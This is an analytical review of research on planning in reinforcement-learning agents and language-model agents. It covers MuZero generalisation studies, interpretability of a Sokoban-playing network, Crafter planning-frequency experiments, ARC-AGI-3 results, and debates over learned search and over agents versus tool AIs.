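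Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game from Procgen, a set of 16 video games that can generate endless levels, and then played unseen levels of that game. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), the model-free agent averaged 0.36 and MuZero averaged 0.50.

Some of this difference came from learning a world model rather than from planning with it. When the model-free agent also learned a world model but did not use it to plan, its score rose to 0.45, apparently because learning to predict what will happen gave the network a better internal description of the game. At most 0.05 of the difference therefore came from using the model to choose actions or to improve the policy, and the experiment does not separate those two uses.

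Improving the model helped more. MuZero normally learns to predict only rewards, values and moves. When Anand and colleagues also trained it to predict its own future internal descriptions of the game, its score rose from 0.50 to 0.64. A similar method gave 0.63, and training it to predict the images on the screen gave 0.57. In the two games where they examined what the network had stored, the agents trained to predict images kept better track of where the characters were. Extra training of this general kind hardly helped agents that had seen only ten levels, and it made a large difference only once they had seen at least 100.

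The researchers tested agents on new tasks in Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as pushing or picking up objects. The agents trained on either 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted new ones without further practice.

| Success rate | Model-free agent | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% |
| New tasks after those 10 | 6.8% | 26.5% |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% |
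| New tasks after those 45 | 10.8% | 17.7% |

MuZero did better on the new tasks but still failed most of the time, and also training it to predict images made little difference. Its advantage was smaller after 45 training tasks than after 10, although one might expect more varied experience to help a planner most.

The design of MuZero's model probably explains some of this. The map of the five rooms is still useful after the food moves because it records the doors separately from the food. MuZero's training does not push its model to record anything that doesn't affect reward, so when the reward changes, the model may lack facts the new task requires. Anand and colleagues suggest this explanation and add that the agent must also discover the new reward. Planning cannot help with that until the agent has seen some evidence.

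When MuZero and the model-free agent could practise on the new tasks, both learned faster than agents trained from scratch. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero reached 94.1% and the model-free agent reached 80.1%. After training on 45 tasks, the two were about equal, at 76.7% and 78.1%.

### Planning over less, and planning less often

These studies tested early versions of MuZero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists later algorithms in the same family that handle chance events, complicated sets of actions and learning from fixed data. In the Pac-Man study, the learned model gave only one prediction for each action, although the ghosts moved partly at random. This limitation, which later designs removed, may explain some of the harm from long searches.

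Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a planning agent that selects a few relevant objects in a scene before each decision and predicts only how those will change. This significantly improved its performance on tasks outside its training. A likely reason is that new scenes differ from old ones mostly in irrelevant details, and the agent avoids errors by not predicting them.

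A second agent in the thesis breaks long tasks into subgoals, which are intermediate situations generated by a network. Zhao found that planners of this kind often pursue situations that cannot occur. Training a separate component to detect these impossible subgoals, and then rejecting them, improved several kinds of planner. This is another case of search selecting for errors in the agent's own predictions, since there is no limit to how good an impossible situation can look.

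In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained an agent to choose between planning and reacting. Its reactive policy consisted of four networks that had learned by imitating a planner on only half of the tasks. It could also use a route-finding program to plan a short, medium or long way ahead. Acting took one unit of time per step, and planning took an extra half unit per step planned. Another network learned by trial and error when to use which method, based on the four networks' uncertainty, the distance to the goal and recent events.

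The table shows the average time each agent used on a task.

| Environment | Agent that chooses | Always reacts | Best fixed amount of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 |
| Open navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 |

The agent that could choose did best in every environment, and always planning at the best fixed distance was much better than never planning. But in the box task, an agent that always made short plans used 306.1 units, more than twice as many as one that never planned. Its model was exact, but it did not look far enough ahead to find the required sequences of pushes.

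The simulated prey described earlier also switched between planning and habit, but its designers supplied the switching rule. Labiosa and Hanna's agent learned its own rule, which relied heavily on information about how uncertain the agent's reactive policy was. Without that information, the agent's average time over the five environments rose from 24.1 to 36.8.

The agent planned less as more of the tasks became familiar, and stopped planning when all of them were familiar. It also planned less when the researchers made its actions slightly unreliable. At the lowest level of noise, the share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from roughly 20% to 5%. The agent had to carry out each plan to the end without looking again, so a mistake early in a long plan spoiled the rest of it.

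In a final experiment in three of the environments, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's choices, and the agent eventually stopped planning in all three. When the same tasks recur, a reactive policy can learn enough from a planner that planning becomes unnecessary. Someone who saw only the finished agent might then conclude that planning had never been useful.

The planner in these experiments had an accurate world model, and its environment did not change while it planned. Labiosa and Hanna recognise that neither condition holds in most real settings.

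### Novelty and model accuracy

A student's laboratory report, *Stress-testing rollout-based planning and benchmarking continuous-time foraging with recurrent neural network agents* (Ansari, 2026), describes a small experiment that varied how new the task was and measured how accurate the learned model remained. The agents had 50 seconds to reach a hidden goal as often as possible in mazes of only 16 cells. Each step took one second, and some agents could also spend 0.3 seconds using a learned model to simulate a path of up to eight steps. The mazes ranged from narrow corridors to nearly open spaces, depending on how many extra walls the program had removed.

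When the test mazes were like the training mazes, agents that planned and agents that did not typically did about equally well. For agents trained in the narrowest mazes, planning helped when up to three walls were removed, but made them do worse than non-planners when five or more were removed. From the narrowest mazes to the most open, the model's accuracy in predicting the next cell fell from almost 100% to about 70%. In the most open mazes, about nine in ten of its errors were predictions that the agent would stay where it was, as if blocked by a wall that was not there. If errors were independent, a model with 70% accuracy would predict eight steps in a row correctly only 6% of the time.

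Model error may not explain the whole loss in Ansari's experiment, because the planning agents also had trouble remembering where the goal was in unfamiliar mazes and had trained differently from the other agents. But the pattern also helps explain the results of the larger experiments.

| | Exact model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of task | Large gain in chess; no net gain in the reacting-and-planning tasks | Small gain in most MuZero tasks, large in Go and Acrobot |
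| New layout, same rules | Large gain in the reacting-and-planning tasks; moderate in Pac-Man mazes | Slight gain in Pac-Man mazes, then a loss with more search; gain or loss in the small mazes, depending on distance from training |
| New goal or new rules | No comparison with search on and off | Some gain on new robot tasks, though the agents also trained differently |

With an exact model, search tends to help more as layouts become less familiar. With a learned model, there is more to gain from planning in new situations because stored responses fail, but the model is also less accurate. For example, an eight-step plan might fail if the model gets any one step wrong.

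| Situation | Stored response succeeds | Accuracy per step | Plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 99% | 92% |
| Somewhat new | 60% | 97% | 78% |
| Very new | 30% | 85% | 27% |

Planning helps little in the familiar situation, a great deal in the somewhat new one, and not at all in the very new one. The planner would do better if it replanned after each step, and worse if its value function also failed.

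Search adds hundreds of rating points even in ordinary chess games, where little is new, because chess is so difficult that no network has yet learned everything a search can find. Planning can therefore help either when a task differs from past tasks or when it exceeds what the system could learn from them.

The value function is a third variable, and these experiments seldom measure it separately. One good test would be to run Leela with and without search on the altered chess boards, using the exact rules. The boards range from slightly unusual to bizarre, so the results would show whether search becomes more useful as positions get stranger, or less useful because the value function fails along with the policy. There seems to be no such published experiment.

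## Planning that arises in trained networks without being built in

The programmers of AlphaZero and MuZero wrote the search procedure, and training produced the rest. Part of the discovery claim is that training can also produce the search procedure. Training may fail to produce one even on tasks where a planner would perform best.

### What training is able to find

Hubinger and colleagues list features of a training process that should make a network more or less likely to learn to search. They support the list with general arguments and offer no experiments.

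Training by small steps can produce a planner only if a series of small changes leads to one and performance rises more or less steadily along the way. Hubinger and colleagues call this condition *reachability*. A planner's parts may be useless on their own, so reaching one depends largely on whether training can get through stretches where performance stalls or dips.

There is some reason to think such paths exist. A network with a rough value function can gain from looking one step ahead, and then from looking two. A world model can also be useful before the network does any search. Anand and colleagues' model-free agent scored higher when it learned a world model, even though it never used that model to plan.

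The network must also be able to represent a planner, which a lookup table cannot do. Recurrent networks are better candidates because they feed their own results back in and repeat the same calculation. Memory between steps helps by letting the network continue a half-finished plan after the next move.

As noted earlier, a bias towards short descriptions favours search. In training, this bias may come from a penalty on large weights, weight sharing between parts of the network, the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions, or limited capacity. Increasing a network's size can therefore make search more or less likely, because a bigger network can represent more procedures but also has more room for stored responses.

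Penalties on computation make learned optimisers less likely to arise, and Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can contain one. A learned search also has less to do when programmers have already built one in.

### Vendrov's objection and Wentworth's reply

Ivan Vendrov argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that the appeal to short descriptions misrepresents how training works. A programmer often wants the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, and with no limit on computation, that program is usually some kind of search. Gradient descent instead optimizes for the best approximate answer within a fixed amount of computation, for example 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. Any computation used for search can't be used for a better policy.

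Suppose a network has 50 steps and needs ten to judge one option well. It can judge five options in turn, or use all 50 steps to recognise the best option directly. It could also judge many options in parallel, but each would then get only a fraction of the multiplications. Vendrov therefore expects training to produce bundles of heuristics or feedback control more often than search. The main exception is a task with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as finding a way through random mazes.

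Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replies that this picture of search is too narrow, because people seldom list whole plans and score them. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first look for a free hour, because time is scarce, and then pick a nearby shop. Wentworth calls a process *general-purpose search* if it takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan that achieves it.

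Such a process needs heuristics, but it can generate them, for example by solving an easier version of the problem with some constraints removed. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a useful guide to which corridors to try first. The same guide works for many goals in that maze. Search also breaks problems into smaller ones of the same kind. For example, a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may contain one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A single procedure that accepts different goals can handle all these smaller problems, and Wentworth expects training to favour it because it is compact.

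Vendrov accepted part of this in a comment on Wentworth's essay, where he called the existence of general ways to generate heuristics a strong argument for expecting learned search. He thought the argument from smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, which excludes the transformers behind language models. He still rejected the argument from compactness. He thought networks generalise because training keeps their weights small, which need not make their descriptions short. Another reader suspected that small weights and short descriptions are roughly equivalent, and the exchange did not settle the question.

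Both accounts predict planning in a recurrent network trained on randomly generated puzzles. They differ about networks without recurrence trained on tasks full of regularities. Vendrov expects these networks to learn mostly heuristics, while Wentworth expects them to learn general search if the training problems vary enough. Wentworth's account also implies that one could give the learned search a new goal without retraining it, and that a system might improve abruptly once it learned general search.

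The two essays use "search" in different senses. Vendrov means evaluating several candidates and returning the best, which is close to planning in the narrow sense. A system could meet Wentworth's definition without comparing the consequences of different actions, so finding general-purpose search in a network would not by itself show that the network plans.

### A Sokoban player without a built-in search

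The most thorough evidence comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained a recurrent network to play it by model-free learning, and nothing in the network's design simulates moves or compares routes. The network stores a set of numbers for each square of the board and updates them from the numbers on that square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. In the main version, three layers each do this three times before every move, and the numbers carry over to the next move.

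After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of new levels with four boxes. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and an agent with a built-in method of simulating ahead solved 84%. The network's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, compared with a reported 34% for the agent that simulated ahead. When Guez and colleagues made the network wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty.

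Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and found a similar gain, 4.7% from six extra steps. In the levels that it solved only with the extra steps, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The network also learned in training to gain time by itself, sometimes walking in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Making it wait six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles.

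Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects: adapting to new situations, learning from little data and making use of extra time. A network that shows these effects is plausibly planning, but it might also use the extra time to form a better description of the board and then apply heuristics to it. A programmed tree search guided by a small network of this family still solved more of the hardest levels (94% in ten hours) than a larger network did alone (80% in less than 48 minutes).

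### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of this kind that played on 8-by-8 boards. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, the direction of the next push. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

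For a square with internal activity $g$, a list of 32 numbers, the probe calculates a score

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

for each answer $k$ (up, down, left, right or never) and picks the highest. It learns the lists of weights $w_k$ from recorded games. With only 160 weights in all, it has little capacity to work out a route by itself.

The probes predicted future moves far better than similar probes given only the board. Their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The predictions also improved while the agent waited, as one would expect if it were still working on its plan.

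A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe may be able to read likely pushes from the activity of a network that keeps track of boxes and walls for some other purpose. To find out whether the activity affects behaviour, one has to change it and see what the agent does.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. To change its plan, they added the probe's own weights to the activity at chosen squares,

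$$g' = g + w_k,$$

using "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels where the choice concerned the agent's own path and 200 where it concerned the path of a box. For comparison, they repeated it with random weights of similar size.

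| Layer changed | Agent's path | Random weights | Box's path | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes often succeeded too, presumably because there were only two routes and disturbing the short one could be enough. But changes using the probes' weights worked much better, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan the probe read from the network also switched to the long route. This is good evidence that the agent acts on what the probes read.

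Those levels were simple and made for the purpose. On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found a much larger gap between how well probes predicted moves and how well changing the activity they read controlled those moves. Their probe for box directions scored 86.4 out of 100 for prediction, and changing the activity it read redirected the next push in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if any workable alternative direction counted. Their probe for the agent's directions scored 72.3 for prediction, but changing the corresponding activity worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% if any workable alternative counted. A researcher relying on prediction alone would have thought both kinds of activity important.

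### How the network builds its plans

A system can have a plan without having compared it with others. Taufeeque and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024 and tentatively concluded that the network did not search. They found no sign that it held several plans at once or gave each a value, and it did not need more thinking time on levels that would take a standard search program more work.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the procedure through the network's weights. Some of the numbers for each square stand for a future push or step in a particular direction, and a path is a chain of high numbers. The network builds these chains as follows:

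1. It raises the numbers next to boxes and targets.
2. Each pass extends the chains, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Straight extensions are stronger than turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked chain and erase it.
4. Where two chains lead a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

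In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active. Wiping the memory of the 59 sets of numbers that they had identified as holding the plan reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. They found the same components in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points.

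The weights that extend a chain encode where a push will move a box, so they are part of a world model. The network tends to take short routes because their chains usually connect first, not because it adds up the reward along each route, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. This can still count as planning, since the route-finding program described earlier, which spreads out from the food until it reaches the animal, also finds a short route without scoring complete ones. The Sokoban network follows several possible routes to their consequences and acts on one that survives. That seems enough for planning in the narrow sense, though its model and its way of comparing routes are crude.

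The result fits the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues proposed. The network has memory and repeats its calculations, and it applies the same weights to every square, so one small rule for extending a path works anywhere on the board. Training could plausibly also reach this rule in small steps, because extending a path by one square already helps with short pushes. But memory between moves may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence.

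### Look-ahead in chess, foraging and verse

Leela's chess network is a harder case for Vendrov, because it passes each position only once through a fixed series of layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without its tree search, on puzzles with a single best line of play that simple heuristics were unlikely to find. One of their methods, *activation patching*, copies internal activity from one run of a network into another to see how the output changes. Patching the activity at the squares where later moves of the solution would land had unusually large effects on the network's choice of first move.

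The earlier study followed only one line of play, so it could not show whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

The network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles where the network seems to find the solution and then lose it during its calculation. It concludes that learned preferences about moves override the look-ahead. A network can therefore do some planning and still act mostly on stored responses, like a rat that presses a lever out of habit even though it knows the food has become unpleasant.

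Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape with predators and patches of food that run out. They reported planning-like behaviour in agents with no built-in world model. This is weaker evidence than the interventions in Sokoban, because a good memory for places combined with useful habits might produce similar behaviour.

Planning also arises outside games. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Possible rhyme words were active inside the model before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed one of these words or introduced another, the model often wrote a new line that led naturally to a different ending. The model was therefore preparing for a word several words ahead, although its basic training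 was to predict the next one. However, Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompts examined, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

In Sokoban, chess and verse, the best next step depends on later ones, and the networks were trained on a huge variety of examples. The researchers also chose tasks where they expected to find planning, and in chess they chose individual positions for the same reason. These cases show that ordinary training can produce some planning, but not how often it does. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

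### Beyond the training levels

A learned procedure would be most useful if it worked on problems unlike those in training. The Sokoban network's success with seven boxes is encouraging, but those boards were the same size as the training boards. The network's final part cannot accept a larger board, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read off the next move, and tested the result on levels other people had collected.

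| Size of level | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| No larger than in training | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

Board size cannot explain all the failures, because the replacement part also made mistakes and the collected levels were evidently hard even at the familiar size. A simpler test used long but straightforward zigzag corridors. The network solved them on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on every larger board, no matter how much computing time it had. A standard route-finding program would not have had this limit.

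The network seems to fail on larger levels because long chains fade. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. The procedure learned in training was therefore more general than the network's performance suggested, but researchers had to understand it to make it work at that scale.

All these levels kept Sokoban's rules and goal, so they don't test Wentworth's prediction that a learned search will accept new goals, or whether the network could adapt to new rules. The network's knowledge of what a push does is fixed in its weights, so if boxes began to slide until they hit something, it would presumably still plan to leave them in places where they could no longer stop.

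## Language-model agents on unfamiliar tasks

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model can read a new rule as text, such as that boxes now slide, and use it in whatever it writes next without further training. Language models now also work as *agents*, which receive a description of a situation, reply with an action, and then receive a description of the result.

### Planning in text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use its own text as working memory. In the five-room example, a model might write that the door from B to E is shut, that waiting there achieves nothing, and that going back through A, C and D reaches the food in four moves. Those sentences then influence which move it writes. If the model writes predictions of the consequences of several actions and its move depends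 on comparing them, it is planning in the narrow sense.

Much of this process is set during training, however. Developers train models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers and strengthening the reasoning that led to correct ones. This selects for habits of thought, such as listing options or going back after a contradiction. The habits influence which options a model considers, while the text it is given supplies the facts of the case. A model can fail on an unfamiliar case because it lacks a fact or because its habits lead it to overlook the option that matters.

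The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes tests of how well AI systems adapt, argued in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that models rely mostly on habits. It held that they reason well only in familiar fields where their answers could be checked exactly during training. In its view, models still depend on training for particular tasks, but now learn chains of reasoning instead of answers.

A written plan may also have little to do with what the model does. The model could be repeating a memorized procedure without comparing options, or it could choose its action by a calculation that doesn't appear in the text, like the model that prepared a rhyme before starting the line. One can test for this, as with Sokoban, by changing the plan and seeing whether the actions change too.

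### How often to plan

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) used two environments to test how often a language-model agent should write a new plan. In Partially Observable Graph Search, the agent has to reach a target in a network of points but sees only the links near its current position. Crafter is a survival game, based loosely on Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. It has 22 achievements, and every game takes place in a newly generated world.

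The agent was Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, without extra training. Paglieri and colleagues told it either never to plan or to plan every one, two, four, eight or more steps, and ran each version 100 times. Planning at an intermediate frequency worked best in both environments. These are the results for Crafter.

| Planning | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
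| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Agents that planned at every step used 69 times as much text as agents that never planned, and earned almost no extra reward. Even the best planning frequency added less than one achievement out of 22, if the reward is the share of achievements unlocked.

To explain this, Paglieri and colleagues compare the benefit of a new plan with its cost. The benefit is the reward the agent can expect with the new plan minus the reward it can expect if it keeps the old one. This difference tends to grow as the old plan goes out of date, which happens faster when the plan is very detailed, the planner is inaccurate or the world changes quickly. The cost is

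$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

The first term is for computation and the second for time, which was zero here because both environments wait for the agent. The third is for instability, the harm from changing plans too often:

$$C_{\text{noise}} = k\,f\,(1-\bar Q),$$

where $f$ is how often the agent plans, $\bar Q$ is the average quality of its plans on a scale from 0 to 1, and $k$ is a constant. By this formula, an agent with plans of quality 0.9 can replan four times as often as one with plans of quality 0.6 for the same instability. The formula is only a way of thinking about the problem, since nobody measured $k$ or $\bar Q$.

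An invented example shows how frequent replanning can cause instability. An agent stands in a corridor with an exit 10 steps away at each end. Both exits are equally good, so each new plan picks one at random. An agent that plans once gets out in 10 steps. One that replans every 4 steps takes 34 on average, and one that replans at every step takes 100. But the agent that plans only once can get stuck if one of the exits is locked.

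The graph task showed a similar pattern. The agent that planned at every step went straight back to the point it had just left more often than any other agent, though the agent that never planned also did this a lot. Planners that search with a fixed model often benefit from replanning at every step, probably because they usually reach the same conclusion unless something has changed, but a language model can write a different plan each time. Paglieri and colleagues add that longer texts may distract the model from what matters.

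The paper also reports that other models did best with a roughly intermediate amount of planning, but the results are less consistent than it suggests. A smaller Llama model did sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. In the graph task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it never planned or planned every 16 steps, which usually meant a single plan at the start. The task may have been too easy for it to need more planning.

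Planning in the narrow sense means comparing the consequences of possible actions, and the plans in these experiments often did not do this. Of the 16 instructions later used to produce training examples, most asked for a subgoal or a sequence of steps, and only one explicitly asked the model to compare approaches. The experiments therefore measure the value of writing down intentions at least as much as the value of comparing consequences.

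### Training a model to choose when to plan

A model told to plan only when necessary tended to plan always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 Crafter games played by the much larger 70B model. One version learned from the larger model's plans and actions, and another from the actions alone. Both then practised the game with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. For comparison, two more versions received only the reinforcement learning.

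| Training | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Examples only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Examples, then practice | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Planning helped the agent only when it had examples. Without them, planning made it perform worse, and practice did not teach it to plan well. With examples, the final agent slightly outscored the untrained 70B model while writing 85% less text than that model's best version. The agent planned less often and more briefly as it improved. Another language model judged that the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and had good reason to abandon another 41%.

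Part of the gain may come from learning with plans rather than planning during the game. When Paglieri and colleagues penalised the agent for each token of a plan, it planned less, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that the agent had absorbed much of the reasoning into its weights, as MuZero's policy did when it learned from search. Learning to predict the game's next observation, a skill that could help with planning, lowered the score.

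When the trained agent followed plans written by people, after about 20 attempts it collected a diamond, which completed the game. It never managed this with its own plans. Its actions therefore depended on the text of the plan, and better plans let it get further.

Crafter's worlds differed from game to game, but the rules stayed the same and the agent had practised under them. In a harder test, the agent would be told neither the rules nor the goal.

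### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of the same name, made up of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then find a sequence of moves that reaches it. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblances to existing games, and made the private games used for scoring unlike the public ones.

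If a typical successful person completes a level in $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, the system's score for that level is

$$(h/a)^2,$$

with a cap for systems that do much better than people. Taking twice as many actions as the person therefore earns 25%. Official runs stop a system after five times the human number, so every completed level earns at least 4%, and later levels count for more. A total of 0.5% means that the system completed at most an eighth of the levels, weighted in this way.

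The claim that people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Scores also depend on the *harness*, the program that passes observations and actions between the model and the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, so the model doesn't have to figure out the game again before every move.

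| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Harness not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | | |
| By 30 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | | | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | | | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | | | 100% |

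The March score comes from *ARC-AGI-3*, the June score from Karten's *Continual Harness*, and the Opus 5 score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September scores. The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists Astra at 99.95%. That matches Astra's Provider Adapter score, so the November scores probably come from that harness and do not continue the Standard column. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the common comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% for mixing Provider Adapter and Standard scores.

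Even in the Standard column, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about half a year. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. These results are strong evidence that language models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few moves.

It is much less clear that planning made the difference. The test shows progress on unfamiliar tasks but cannot isolate the cause, because it does not compare a model that plans with the same model prevented from planning. The newer models may explore better, infer rules better, remember more or plan better. Memory can matter a lot. In OpenAI's experiment on the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its past reasoning and condensed older history. That reasoning contained plans, but also everything the model had worked out about the rules.

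Astra's results at different reasoning settings do not settle whether planning helps either. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness, twice its score at "low", and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize does not explain what "none" turns off, and a model can still plan in its visible replies.

There are signs that Astra plans. Its notes record the positions of objects, the rules it has inferred and sequences of future moves. In a separate harness that let it run code, it wrote a simulator and search programs for each game, and checked its predictions against what happened. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. This is very close to the narrow definition of planning, using a world model Astra had just learned. To measure how much planning helps, one could let Astra keep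 its notes on the rules but stop it from simulating moves.

The games may also be more familiar to the models than their designers intended. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the pattern does not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

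### Agents, tools and services

Competition between products has favoured reasoning in text at least once. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, *chain of thought*, the practice of writing out steps before answering, began as a technique that outside researchers applied to OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and sold it as part of its o1 model. But buyers also care about cost, and few would pay for 69 times as much text to get the tiny gain that constant planning brought in Crafter.

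Kokotajlo expects AI agents to outcompete people with AI tools because agents can use the same tools and will eventually do the person's part faster and better, leaving the person with nothing to add. In chess, people working with programs were for a time stronger than programs alone, but now the people mostly hinder the programs. Kokotajlo acknowledges that regulation could keep agents from using the tools.

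Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons why systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise people. Systems that act save the time and money spent on human approval. They can also become more intelligent, because they can choose what data to collect, which calculations to run and how to improve their own design.

How much time a system saves depends on its autonomy and speed. If it takes a second to make each decision and a person takes a minute to approve it, 1,000 decisions take about 17 hours with approval and 17 minutes without. A system that follows a preset policy saves just as much time, and a planner may save less because it is slower.

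A system that chooses its own data needs control over its experiments, but it often doesn't need to plan. Suppose a pipe has 1,024 sections with a leak in one of them, and testing a joint between sections shows which side the leak is on. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining stretch finds the leak in ten tests, whereas testing the joints in random order would take about 680 on average. The faster system doesn't need to plan because it follows a preset rule. Planning matters more when experiments are expensive, affect one another or have no standard procedure.

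Kokotajlo's argument relies on planning in cases where an agent must replace a person's judgment in situations its makers did not foresee, or must gather resources for a distant goal. In both cases, the agent also needs an accurate enough world model. For a distant goal, it must also be allowed to keep acting for a long time.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler instead expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. One service might draft plans for a railway, another predict their effects and a third look for faults, while people choose between the results. Other services would develop new ones. A society could then have very capable AI without any single agent pursuing open-ended goals.

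This is consistent with the claim that planners perform better, since some of these services would plan. Drexler and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether competition will reward giving one system broad goals and the freedom to pursue them, and evidence that planning helps in a puzzle game does not settle that question.

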